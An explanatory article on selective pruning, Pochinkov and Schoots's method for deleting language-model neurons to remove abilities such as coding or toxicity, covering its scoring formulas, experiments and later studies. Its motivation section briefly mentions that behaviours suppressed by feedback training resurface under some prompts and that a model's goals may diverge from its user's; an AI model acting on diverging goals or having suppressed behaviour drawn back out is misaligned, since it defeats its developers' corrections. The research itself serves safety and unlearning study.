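# Selective pruning: Nicky Pochinkov's work on separating and removing the capabilities of language models

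## The question and the pruning method

Selective pruning is a method for removing one ability from a trained language model by deleting some of its neurons. Nicky Pochinkov, an independent researcher in Dublin, and Nandi Schoots of King's College London developed it to find out whether one can delete the neurons that let a model write code and still have a model that handles ordinary text. Nobody designs a language model with a separate part for coding. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and any division of labour inside the model arises along the way. The neurons that matter for code could easily have been the same ones that matter for everything else, in which case deleting them would have wrecked the whole model.

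### Neurons, pruning and unlearning

The models studied are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers (768 in a small model like Meta's OPT-125M) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the token's numbers, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

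A neuron is one unit inside a block. For a given input its output is a single number, its activation. The feed-forward block computes

output = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the token's list of numbers, W_in and W_out are tables of learned weights, b_in and b_out are learned offsets, and σ is a function that turns negative values into zero or something close to it. A feed-forward neuron is one entry in the middle of this, after σ and before W_out. OPT-125M has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers, so 36,864 in all. Attention blocks have no such middle layer, but they do have something comparable. Each block contains several attention heads, and each head computes a weighted sum of values from the tokens it attends to. One dimension of that sum, taken just before the head writes its result back to the residual stream, is an attention neuron (the papers call it a "pre-out"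 neuron).

Engineers have pruned neural networks for decades, mostly to make them smaller and cheaper to run. They delete the weights or neurons that contribute least and try to preserve performance. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) instead tried to reduce performance on only one task. They wanted to study separability, meaning how far one can remove an ability without harming another, rather than make the model smaller. They deleted whole neurons, whereas most pruning methods delete individual weights.

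Their method also belongs to machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular data, knowledge or abilities without retraining it from scratch. Most unlearning research has concerned data points. For example, someone asks a company to erase their records, as privacy law allows, and the company wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. Unlearning a skill is different because a model learns a skill such as Python from a huge number of files, and no particular file is the one to forget. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore aim to remove ability on a dataset that exemplifies a behaviour, such as toxicity, or a skill, such as coding. As they concede, the method works only where some dataset captures the unwanted ability neatly, and no such dataset exists for many of the abilities one might worry about.

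### Why remove an ability at all

Pochinkov had a safety reason and a scientific reason for this work. The safety reason is that some skills are dangerous, either because people will misuse a model that has them or because the model's own goals may diverge from its user's. Developers commonly train models further on human feedback to correct bad behaviour. This can suppress a behaviour, but people keep finding prompts that bring it back, which suggests that the model still has the underlying knowledge. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesised that deleting the responsible neurons would be more likely to remove the behaviour than to hide it. They chose coding as a stand-in for the kind of skill they had in mind for later, such as manipulation, because coding is a powerful skill with excellent datasets and poses little risk in a laboratory.

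The same worry still motivates research on much newer models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses it during training by isolating dangerous knowledge in dedicated modules, which an operator can switch on or off depending on who is using the model.

Pochinkov's scientific reason for the work was to find out whether language models have separable parts. Separability is one aspect of modularity, which means having distinct parts that do distinct jobs. Living things are modular at every scale, and *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022) considered the hypothesis that large neural networks might become modular too. It also described a test that would be a convincing demonstration, which was to remove everything from a model except the parts that write code, give it a passage of Shakespeare, and see whether it continues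 in code.

The longer-term aim of this work was to distinguish a model's "tasks", such as coding, from its "goals". If a distinct part of a model held its goal, one could in principle find that part and replace the goal with a better one. Pochinkov said in 2023 that the pruning experiments had made no direct progress on goals, though he thought they had given him some intuitions about how to make such progress.

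In 2022 Pochinkov looked for modules in the activations of Meta's OPT models and found no strong evidence either way. In 2023 he turned to deleting neurons, and he and Schoots presented the method in *Dissecting Large Language Models* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The longer paper followed in March 2024. That August, Pochinkov and other co-authors added two studies affiliated with AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme.

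### The procedure

Selective pruning uses two datasets. The forget dataset represents the ability to be removed, which here is coding, and consists of a large collection of code from GitHub. The retain dataset represents everything the model should keep. In most of the language-model experiments, it is The Pile, a large public collection of general text.

The researcher runs the model on texts from both datasets and records how every neuron responds over about 100,000 next-token predictions per dataset. Pochinkov and Schoots cut each text off at 1,000 tokens so that the sample would cover a greater variety of texts. They tried samples of a thousand to a million predictions and chose 100,000 as a compromise, because larger samples made the pruning more targeted but proportionally slower. A program can keep running totals for each neuron instead of storing every activation. Unlike many other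 unlearning methods, this one does not need gradients, which measure how each weight affects the model's error. Pochinkov and Schoots ran all the experiments on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

Next comes a measure of how important each neuron is to each dataset. Write N for the number of predictions, z(d) for the neuron's activation at prediction d, and z̄ for its average activation. The paper gives four candidates:

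- Frequency: (number of d with z(d) > 0) / N
- Mean absolute value: (1/N) · Σ |z(d)|
- Root mean square: √[ (1/N) · Σ z(d)² ]
- Standard deviation: √[ (1/N) · Σ (z(d) − z̄)² ]

All of the measures are based on the observation that most neurons sit at or near zero most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots take a value of zero to mean that a neuron carries no information, and a nonzero value to mean that the input contains something relevant to it. Frequency counts how often a neuron rises above zero. This makes sense only for feed-forward neurons, since nothing in the attention block pushes negative values to zero. The mean absolute value and the root mean square measure how far a neuron is from zero, and the root mean square gives extra weight to rare, large values.

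The standard deviation is based on an idea from information theory, that a neuron whose activation never changes gives later layers no information, whatever its value. A neuron stuck at 5 has a mean absolute value and a root mean square of 5, but a standard deviation of 0. If a neuron's activations average zero, its root mean square and standard deviation are equal.

They also considered KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It takes a lot of computation and, more basically, a large KL divergence shows only that a neuron behaves differently on code and on text, not which one it is more active on. Of the four measures above, the mean absolute value performed well most reliably and became the default.

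The score of a neuron is then a ratio:

score = importance on the forget dataset / (importance on the retain dataset + ε)

The small constant ε is there to prevent division by zero. (In *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), one of the two August studies, the fraction appears the other way up, in which case the neurons to delete are the ones with the lowest scores.)

Three invented neurons show what the ratio does. Ignore ε, and suppose that the mean absolute activations came out like this:

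| Neuron | On code | On ordinary text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

If the aim is to forget code and only one neuron can be deleted, the method picks A. Activity on code alone would not separate A from B, since both stand at 0.60. But B is nearly as active on ordinary text. It might, for example, track whether a bracket is still open, which is useful in both Python and English. Deleting B would probably hurt both abilities, whereas deleting A should mostly hurt code. The same table also serves the reverse task of keeping code and forgetting ordinary text. The ratios are inverted, so C has the highest score, 15, and A would be the last neuron to delete.

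The ratio loses information about how large the activations are. A neuron with activations of 0.006 on code and 0.0005 on text also scores 12, unless ε is large enough to lower the score. This neuron hardly does anything on either dataset, so deleting it wastes a place on the list of neurons to prune.

In the main experiments, the researchers ranked the feed-forward neurons by score and deleted the top 2% at each step, or about 737 neurons in OPT-125M. To delete a neuron, they set its incoming weights, offset and outgoing weights to zero, so that it contributed nothing on any input. For an attention neuron, they removed the corresponding weights on either side. After each step, they ran the data through the pruned model, recalculated all the scores, and deleted the next 2%.

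For research purposes, they kept pruning for fifty steps, until no feed-forward neurons remained, and tested the model on both datasets at every step. Someone who wanted to use the pruned model would stop much earlier, for instance once accuracy on the retain dataset had fallen by a tolerable amount. As a baseline, the researchers also deleted neurons at random.

Selective pruning repeats its measurements after each step because, when one part of a model is removed, another part sometimes becomes active and does the same job. Measurements taken only on the intact model would miss these backup neurons, which were not yet active. The evidence that repeating the measurements helps in practice is somewhat mixed. Pochinkov and Schoots compared stepwise pruning with deleting the same number of neurons all at once, using OPT-1.3B, a larger model from the same family. In the early stages, one-step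 pruning did slightly better, by a margin close to the statistical error. Later, deleting more neurons this way sometimes made the model better at code again. One-step pruning is also faster because it needs only one round of measurements, so it is a reasonable choice for anyone who intends to delete only a few per cent of a model.

The procedure leaves three parts of the model unchanged: the embedding, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, the positional embedding, which marks each token's position, and the unembedding, which turns the final list into a prediction. Editing these would be close to blacklisting words. "Import" and "self" are among the most common tokens in Python code, but a model also needs them for ordinary English. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* had also warned that editing the unembedding can change what a model writes while leaving its internal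 processing the same.

Pochinkov and Schoots also chose not to delete individual dimensions of the residual stream. Every layer reads from and writes to that stream, and what a dimension represents can change between layers, so they thought a single dimension was unlikely to correspond to a task like coding.

### Does a large activation mean an important neuron?

Everything so far assumes that the size of a neuron's activations indicates how useful it is. This may not be true, because a feed-forward neuron affects the rest of the model only through its outgoing weights, and none of the four importance formulas includes them. A neuron could be very active on code but have outgoing weights so small that nothing downstream changes, while one that is active only rarely and weakly could still determine some predictions.

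Pochinkov acknowledges the problem in *Modularity in Transformers*, citing *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* by Meyes and colleagues (2020). They studied three small image classifiers and compared several signs that a neuron matters: how strongly it activates, how selectively it responds to one class of image, and how much performance the network loses without it. They concluded that none of these is enough by itself to establish a neuron's importance. Their networks were much smaller than a language model, but there is no obvious reason why the problem would disappear in a larger network.

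In the Llama 2 experiments in *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's model less toxic. Each pruning step removed half a per cent of the feed-forward neurons and half a per cent of the attention neurons. After two steps the model could collapse, with its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test falling to zero and its perplexity (the exponential of its average prediction loss, so higher is worse) rising from about 8 to more than 100,000. They suspect that the pruning had hit a few "critical" feed-forward neurons with very large activations, on which the model's internal rescaling of its numbers depends. The pruning score doesn't measure this kind of importance because it is a ratio. If a neuron is extremely active on everything and slightly more active on toxic comments, its score reflects only the small relative difference.

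The objection can be answered by measuring what the model loses when the neurons are deleted, since the score is only used to choose them. If activation size had nothing to do with usefulness, the top-scoring 2% would be a more or less arbitrary set of neurons, and deleting them would reduce performance on ordinary text about as much as on code. If performance on code falls far more, the deleted neurons did matter more for code, however crude the reasoning used to choose them. It also helps to delete hundreds of neurons at once. Removing one neuron may have no visible effect because others compensate for it, but this is much less likely when the whole group is removed.

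This reply requires measuring the two abilities separately. Research on image networks shows why. One group had found that a unit's selectivity, its tendency to respond to a single class of image, was a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy, and had warned that studying such units might be misleading. The deletion experiments in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) gave a different picture when researchers looked at accuracy on particular classes, because a unit that matters a great deal for one class in a thousand barely changes the average. Work on selective pruning reports forget accuracy and retain accuracy separately for the same reason.

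This reply supports the choice of deleted neurons only as a group, and any one of them may have been irrelevant. If code and text performance had declined together, that would not have shown that the two capabilities are inseparable, because the score used to select neurons could have been at fault and a better one might have separated them.

Setting a neuron to zero removes the information it carried, but it may also feed the later layers a value they rarely see. In a later paper, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed that each neuron has a default activation, usually but not always zero, and that fixing it at any other value adds noise as well as removing information. They tested this on randomly chosen attention neurons in several models. The intact language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time.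 Its accuracy fell to 48% with half of its attention neurons fixed at zero, but only to 51% with the same share fixed at their own most common values. So about a quarter of the damage came from the choice of zero rather than from the loss of the neurons' information. In an image-recognition transformer, the choice between the two made no significant difference.

A quarter is enough to matter when one uses a drop in accuracy to measure what information the deleted neurons held. It matters less when comparing the drops on code and ordinary text, because noise in the residual stream should disturb predictions about both. Code might be more fragile than text, or the reverse, and random deletion checks for this. If zeroing neurons only added noise, deleting them at random would open up as wide a gap between code and text as deleting them by score.

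## Experiments in separating coding from other abilities

In Pochinkov's first pruning results, from 2023, deletion by score separated code from ordinary text much better than random deletion did. In the smallest models, it separated Python from code in general little better than chance. He worked with two families of Meta models, OPT and Galactica (built for scientific text), with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

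### Measuring separability

After each pruning step, Pochinkov measured the model's accuracy on both datasets and plotted one against the other. The path starts at the top right of the graph, where the intact model has high accuracy on both, and ends at the bottom left, where the fully pruned model has close to zero accuracy on both. If every deletion lowers both accuracies in proportion, the path is a straight diagonal. If the early deletions lower only the accuracy on code, the path bows to one side of the diagonal, and it bows to the other side if they lower only the accuracy on ordinary text.

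He summarised the path by the area beneath it, on a scale where a straight diagonal gives 1.0 and perfect separation gives 0 or 2.0, depending on which ability goes first. The separability percentage is the distance from 1.0:

separability = 100 × |1 − area|

So an area of 0.3 and an area of 1.7 both give a separability of 70%. Suppose a model has lost 80% of its code accuracy by the time it has lost 20% of its accuracy on ordinary text, and the path is straight before and after that point. Its separability is then 60%.

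For code and general text, the larger models reached about 65–75% and the smaller ones about 45–65%. For Python and code in general, the smallest models reached less than 10%, and those with 6.7 billion parameters reached 25–35%. Size therefore made more difference to the harder separation, between Python and code in general.

These percentages are rough because the area covers the whole path, including the stretch where the model has too little of both abilities left to be useful. Pochinkov also did not adjust the figures for how well random deletion does. He thought it would make more sense in future to look only at models whose loss is still close to the original model's, since a small change in loss can mean a large change in what a model can do.

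He also gave two caveats. First, the general text came from The Pile, which is around 10% code, so some neurons that matter only for code would have looked useful for general text too. This probably made the two abilities look less separable than they are. Second, he tested only next-token prediction. Many of the tokens in a code file are spaces, line breaks and brackets, which a model can predict without being able to write a working program. To reduce this problem, he also reported accuracy with the 50 most common tokens left out.

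Oddly, accuracy sometimes rose after further deletions. One of Pochinkov's guesses was that the pruning had removed neurons that suppressed code. The reverse task, keeping code and removing everything else, seemed to reach a limit even in the larger models. He suspected this was because code files are full of comments, which require good general English.

### More models, and birds

In their 2024 paper, Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out the parts of The Pile labelled as coming from GitHub, which removed most of the code. They also added three kinds of model: Pythia, a family from the research group EleutherAI; RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one; and a vision transformer, which classifies images.

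In every case accuracy fell further on the forget dataset than on the retain dataset. The largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, lost about 35% of its code accuracy when it had lost 5% of its accuracy on The Pile, and about 80% when it had lost about 20% on The Pile. Code accuracy declined fairly continuously. If the model had a self-contained coding module and the score had identified it, code accuracy should have collapsed while accuracy on The Pile barely moved. The results look more like a gradient, with some neurons that matter mostly for code and many others that matter for both code and general text.

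The same trade-off looks more dramatic in perplexity. In the largest OPT model, perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on The Pile. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 64-fold rise adds ln 64 ≈ 4.16 nats to the loss (nats are the units used with natural logarithms), and a doubling adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss on code thus rose six times as much as the loss on ordinary text. The model's probability for the correct next token fell on average to a sixty-fourth of what it had been on code, and to half on ordinary text. The damage to ordinary text is still considerable, since even OPT-1.3B, the next size down, starts with a loss of only about 2.5 nats on The Pile.

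How well abilities separated also depended heavily on which ones the researchers compared. They tried to remove the vision transformer's ability to recognise 56 classes of bird from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Birds separated well from everything else, but Python separated poorly from code in general, as it had in 2023. The Python files were a subset of the code collection, which may have made the separation harder, but the more obvious reason is that programming languages have much in common.

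### Do programming languages have their own neurons?

Later work on newer models suggests that some programming languages can be separated from others, to a degree that varies with the language and the model. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for feed-forward neurons that are often active on one language and seldom on others. They covered eleven programming languages and English, switched off the neurons they had found for each language, and measured the change in perplexity on all twelve. In Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, this mostly hurt the intended language more than the rest, but the difference was small for C# and Java, which closely resemble several other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, which Meta trained mainly on code, they could clearly separate only English. This roughly matches Pochinkov's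 finding that code is fairly easy to separate from English, while programming languages are hard to separate from one another.

Part of the difficulty may come from how researchers choose the neurons. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, first chose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using the same activation statistics as Kargaran and colleagues. Zeroing the supposed Python neurons cut Python performance by 8% and JavaScript performance by 36%. They then multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient, so that the score also reflects how much the neuron affects the model's predictions. They also had the models write programs and ran those programs, which addresses Pochinkov's worry about next-token prediction. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed every test, before and after they zeroed the Python neurons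 chosen with this second score.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 → 7.9 | 40.9 → 9.2 | 49.4 → 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 76.8 → 43.9 | 98.2 → 97.0 | 76.8 → 60.8 |

In the Llama model, they zeroed only 0.34% of the neurons and almost eliminated its ability to write Python, but its JavaScript performance fell too. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger coding model from Alibaba, removing the chosen neurons barely affected JavaScript. Deleting the same number of neurons at random in Qwen cut Python to 54.9 and JavaScript to 82.3, so removing the chosen neurons damaged Python only somewhat more than random deletion did, but damaged JavaScript far less.

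Selective pruning also relies on activations alone, though it uses a different formula. A score that used gradients would quite possibly have separated Python better in OPT too, but it would have required more computation.

### Feed-forward against attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also compared the two kinds of neuron by pruning one kind at a time in each model. They recorded the largest gap, at any point in the fifty steps, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on The Pile. A larger gap means more selective pruning.

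| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Pruning feed-forward neurons worked much better than pruning attention neurons in OPT and RoBERTa, and clearly better in Galactica. In Pythia the two did about equally well. The paper's text calls feed-forward pruning "marginally more effective" in Pythia, although attention is slightly ahead in these figures. In another comparison in the paper, which stops after twenty steps and uses a more lenient measure of accuracy, feed-forward neurons are ahead by 38.7 to 37.4. The order evidently depends on the measure, and both differences are too small to mean much.

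Pochinkov's tentative explanation in 2023 was that attention blocks mostly do general work, such as gathering relevant context, while feed-forward blocks do task-specific work. He marked this hypothesis as particularly likely to be wrong. Pruning attention neurons tests only part of what attention does, because it removes some of the information a head passes along but does not change how the head selects which tokens to attend to. He also noticed that attention seemed more task-specific in later layers than in early ones, so a single figure for all the attention neurons in a model may hide considerable variation between layers.

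The choice of importance formula made little difference for feed-forward neurons in OPT but a substantial difference in Galactica, which suggests that better formulas may exist. On the reverse task of keeping code and forgetting The Pile, the ranking of the formulas changed, and some ways of pruning attention did worse than random deletion.

### The dropout explanation

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that Pythia differed because of dropout, a training technique that sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on particular combinations of neurons. The developers of OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa used dropout at a rate of 10%, while Pythia's developers used none.

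Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to have the opposite effect. Dropout randomly disables neurons during training, which should lead a network to store what it learns redundantly and so make an ability harder to remove. After seeing the results, they proposed that dropout makes individual neurons more specialised. They cited a 2023 experiment in which Edoardo Pona found that dropout suppresses superposition, where a network represents several unrelated features with the same neurons. If they are right, adding dropout to attention neurons during training might make those neurons more separable too.

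The evidence for this is weak, because Pythia was the only family without dropout and the families differ in other ways. OPT uses a different activation function from the rest, and Galactica's blocks have no learned offsets. The training data differ too. EleutherAI trained Pythia on The Pile, which was also the retain dataset.

The figures for the individual models don't fit the explanation very well either. On feed-forward neurons, Pythia scored 6 points below Galactica, but Galactica scored 7 points below OPT even though those two have the same dropout rate, so something other than dropout can evidently produce a difference of this size. Pythia also scored highest of the four on attention neurons, 18 points above OPT, which a theory about dropout in feed-forward layers does not explain.

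A proper test would compare models that differ only in dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained such models for *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* to find out whether dropout still helps when a model sees its training data only once. They found that it makes models worse. They also tried to edit individual facts in BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words. One editing method succeeded more often on the versions trained without dropout, and another worked equally well with or without it. They suspect that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which is close to what Pochinkov and Schoots originally expected.

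This is only limited evidence against the dropout explanation, because changing one fact differs from removing a broad skill, and the editing results come from a single kind of model. Liu and colleagues also trained versions of Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout, and released their models. Running selective pruning on those matched versions would settle the question with fairly little work.

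### Whole heads and rotated neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots tried several variations on the method, most of which did no better. In one, they deleted whole attention heads, because the neurons within a head often seem to have related functions. They scored each head by the mean or median of its neurons' importance. In the twenty-step comparison, the largest gap between code and The Pile was 15.1 points for OPT and Galactica and 18.9 for Pythia, compared with 35 to 38 points when individual attention neurons were deleted.

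Newer work makes attention heads look more promising. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose heads by how much damage removing them does. They switched off random subsets of heads, recorded how well the model solved coding problems, and fitted a regression that assumes only a few heads matter much. This took one or two hundred evaluations, while testing each head in Llama 3.1 8B individually would take 1,024.

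Across six Llama and Qwen models, zeroing the top five heads for code lowered the score on a programming benchmark by 7 to 49 percentage points. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.7 to 3.7 points. Coding scores fell much more in the Qwen models (35 to 49 points) than in the Llama models (7 to 12). Bair and colleagues report that larger models generally show stronger localisation, much as Pochinkov had found larger models more separable. For code, however, this holds only in the Llama family, since the smallest Qwen model lost more than the larger ones.

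They also set aside a few "universal" heads, which affect several tasks at once. Zeroing one of these in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 63 points on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. A method based on average activity can't detect such heads directly, and deleting even one by mistake would ruin the separation. This may partly explain why pruning whole heads worked so badly in the earlier experiments. The tests also differ, since a model can predict most of a program's tokens correctly and still fail to write one that works. The five heads are necessary for coding but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, models that kept the heads for a task but lost most of the others performed quite poorly.

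Another variation considered the possibility that individual attention neurons are the wrong units to prune. Nothing between a head's value weights and its output weights favours one set of coordinates over another, so an ability could lie along a direction that mixes many neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots used singular value decomposition, a standard way of rewriting a matrix in terms of perpendicular directions, to give each head a new set of neurons without changing what the intact model computes. Pruning the new neurons worked no better than pruning the old ones, and perhaps slightly worse. Pochinkov took this as a hint that the original neurons may be reasonable units, but he acknowledged that singular value decomposition may be the wrong tool for finding better ones.

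### Replacing neurons with values other than zero

The researchers also tried to make up for a deleted neuron's usual contribution. They recorded its mean activation on the retain dataset and adjusted the block's output as though the neuron always had that value. This did not work well in early tests on attention neurons.

Pochinkov and colleagues later compared fixing neurons at zero with fixing each one at its most common activation, which they call "peak ablation". They found that value by sorting a neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. They fixed the attention neurons in steps of 10% and repeated the experiment with three random selections. The table shows next-token accuracy with half the attention neurons fixed.

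| Value given to the neurons | Mistral 7B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60.1% | 55.1% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 42.4% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 41.8% |
| Values from random characters | 27.0% | 26.0% |

The ranking is clear in Mistral because the results hardly varied between selections. In OPT, accuracy with zeroed neurons varied by nearly 3 points between selections, about as much as the advantage of the most common value. The ranking does not hold in RoBERTa with 90% of its attention neurons fixed, where zero gave 11.2% and the most common value gave 6.4%. The only consistent result across Mistral and OPT is that feeding a network activations from unrelated input does far more harm than using any constant.

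The study measures general damage rather than selectivity, because it used randomly chosen neurons and tested the language models only on The Pile. The earlier adjustment could in principle have favoured ordinary text over code, because it used mean values from the retain dataset.

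## Which neurons different subjects share

Related subjects presumably share more neurons than unrelated ones, since Python is hard to separate from other code and birds are easy to separate from other photographs. Pochinkov tested this in 2024 by removing one subject at a time from a model and measuring the damage to dozens of others. In 2022, he had looked for the same kind of pattern without removing anything.

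### Comparing activations

Pochinkov did the 2022 work under John Wentworth in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, he rejected two existing ways to look for modules. The first treats a network as a graph and checks whether its neurons form tightly connected clusters, but attention blocks are hard to represent as a graph. The second looks for a bottleneck, where one module passes a condensed summary to the next. The residual stream carries the input past every block, which hides any bottleneck in the model as a whole. For single blocks, the calculation soon needs more memory than a computer has.

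So he compared activations instead, using ten texts: four articles from the news site Vox, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. He ran 512 tokens of each through OPT-125M and OPT-2.7B and recorded the model's internal state after every layer, at ten positions near the end of the text. He calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of states, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

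In the first layer, nearly all the states looked alike. In later layers they differed more overall, but the states for machine-learning papers resembled one another, as did those for pieces of Linux code. The states for Vox articles, which share a house style but not a topic, had little in common. Pochinkov thought the model might be responding more to the knowledge a text calls for than to its style. He found no strong evidence for or against modules.

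A clearer pattern would not have answered the question either. Two pieces of code share many tokens, so the model's internal states may be similar just because the inputs are. The measure also compares states after a whole block, which every text passes through, so it can't identify the neurons responsible. Activity alone doesn't establish importance, so only deleting a part could show whether the model needs it for a task.

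Cosine similarity also ignores length, as Pochinkov himself pointed out, so a state close to zero can count as identical to a very large one. A reader suggested checking directly which sections of the network "light up" for different topics, as in a brain scan. Pochinkov replied that he had had this analogy in mind, but his method had not followed it as well as he would have liked.

### Removing one subject at a time

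The 2024 study came out of AI Safety Camp, where Pochinkov led a project called "Modelling Trajectories of Language Models". The project was mainly about predicting the themes of the text a model is about to write, for example that a recipe's ingredients will probably be followed by its instructions. The camp lists two papers from the team: the study of neuron ablation described above and *Modularity in Transformers*, which Pochinkov wrote with Thomas Jones and Mohammed Rashidur Rahman.

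They used an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B and collected 19 kinds of text, including code, biology, patents, court opinions and philosophy papers. For each kind, they pruned feed-forward neurons until the model lost about 20% of its next-token accuracy on it. They then measured accuracy on the other 18 and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions sorted by subject. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the intact model's accuracy.

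| Text removed | Tested on | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | Professional medicine questions | 65% |
| PubMed Central | College biology questions | 70% |
| PubMed Central | Code | 96% |
| PhilPapers (philosophy papers) | Philosophy questions | 77% |
| PhilPapers | EuroParl (European Parliament proceedings) | 44% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers, many on programming) | Code | 76% |
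| Code | StackExchange | 86% |
| Chemistry | High-school chemistry questions | 86% |
| Patents | High-school chemistry questions | 70% |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | Professional law questions | 100% |

The medical results are the best evidence of shared neurons. Pruning neurons chosen using PubMed Central papers damaged performance on medicine and biology questions, which look nothing like those papers, and left code almost intact. The percentages probably understate the loss, because each question has four options and random guessing would get about a quarter of them right. If the intact model answered 60% of the medical questions correctly, a pruned model with 65% of that accuracy would answer 39% correctly, and the margin over guessing would shrink from 35 percentage points to 14.

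Other results are harder to interpret. Pruning for PhilPapers reduced the model's accuracy on philosophy papers by 22%, but it reduced accuracy on EuroParl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings, by 56%. Pruning for EuroParl itself reduced accuracy on EuroParl by only 22%, because the researchers chose to stop at a loss of about 20%. Language may explain the larger loss. EuroParl covers many European languages, and if PhilPapers also contains some text that isn't English, the method may have picked out neurons for foreign languages along with neurons for philosophy.

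The effects are often lopsided. Removing StackExchange hurt code more than removing code hurt StackExchange, and the researchers saw similar asymmetries with images. One explanation is that StackExchange draws on most of what code needs and on much else. Another is that the researchers pruned more neurons for some subjects than for others. They deleted 3.4% of Mistral's feed-forward neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so a subject that is hard to remove could require several times as many deletions as an easy one. Comparing the effects at an equal number of deletions would help to distinguish these explanations.

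Accuracy also rose in places. After the removal of code, the score on abstract algebra rose to 118% of its original level, but this is weak evidence that the coding neurons had been getting in the way. The figures reported for this subject all fit a starting score of 28 right answers out of 100, slightly above the 25 expected from guessing. The increase is therefore about five questions, which is roughly the standard error of such a score. With dozens of subjects and 19 removals, a few increases of this size are to be expected.

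The law result may reflect the test more than the model. Pochinkov and his co-authors count it as a failure of the method that removing court opinions left the professional law score unchanged. But that score also stayed at 100% after most of the other removals, and European history stayed at exactly 100% after 14 of the 19. These two scores may not have been measuring knowledge, since they hardly changed whatever was removed.

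For images, the researchers used a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 100 classes, grouped into 20 broader categories. They pruned it until it lost 50% or 80% of its accuracy on one category. The model used many of the same neurons for insects and other invertebrates, and accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together. Pruning was much less selective at the 80% target. The researchers suspect that the attention layers, which they did not prune, still supplied enough information to recognise the category, so the pruning had to remove generally useful neurons.

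The fraction in the paper's scoring formula is almost certainly printed upside down. The paper selects the neurons with the highest scores, which under the printed formula would be those least specific to the subject. Deleting them would have hurt performance on the targeted text less than on other text, but in nearly every case performance on the targeted text fell more.

### An untrained model as a control

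The researchers also compared the lists of selected neurons directly. If N₁ is the set selected for one subject and N₂ the set for another, the overlap is

overlap = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁|

or the share of the first subject's neurons that the second subject also uses. Suppose that biology has 1,000 selected neurons, medicine has 400, and 200 are on both lists. The overlap is 20% from the side of biology and 50% from the side of medicine. Two lists drawn at random, each with 3.4% of the model's neurons, would overlap by about 3.4%. (The paper is inconsistent about the size of the lists for Mistral. The text gives 3.4%, but a caption gives the top 1%.)

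In the trained Mistral, the neurons selected for similar sources overlapped heavily, for instance those for the three collections of biomedical text, or those for Ubuntu users' chat logs and the forum Hacker News. This suggests that training produced neurons for medicine and neurons for computing. To check, the researchers repeated the selection on a model of the same design with random weights, which can't perform any task and so can't have neurons that specialise in one.

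The untrained model's overlaps still resembled those of the trained model. The sizes differed, but many of the pairs of subjects that overlapped most after training also overlapped substantially without it. The vision transformer gave a similar result. In both models, training mostly reduced the extreme overlaps, especially between dissimilar subjects, while similar subjects kept or increased their overlap. For example, the two vehicle categories shared few neurons in the random vision model and considerably more in the trained one.

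Pochinkov and his co-authors conclude that some of the structure exists before training and that training refines it. They connect this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network happens to contain small subnetworks that would train well on their own. The experiment doesn't really test that hypothesis, which concerns the particular random weights a network starts from, because the random model had new weights rather than the ones Mistral started from. The two models have only their design and the texts in common, so neuron 500 in a layer of the random model has no connection with neuron 500 in the trained Mistral.

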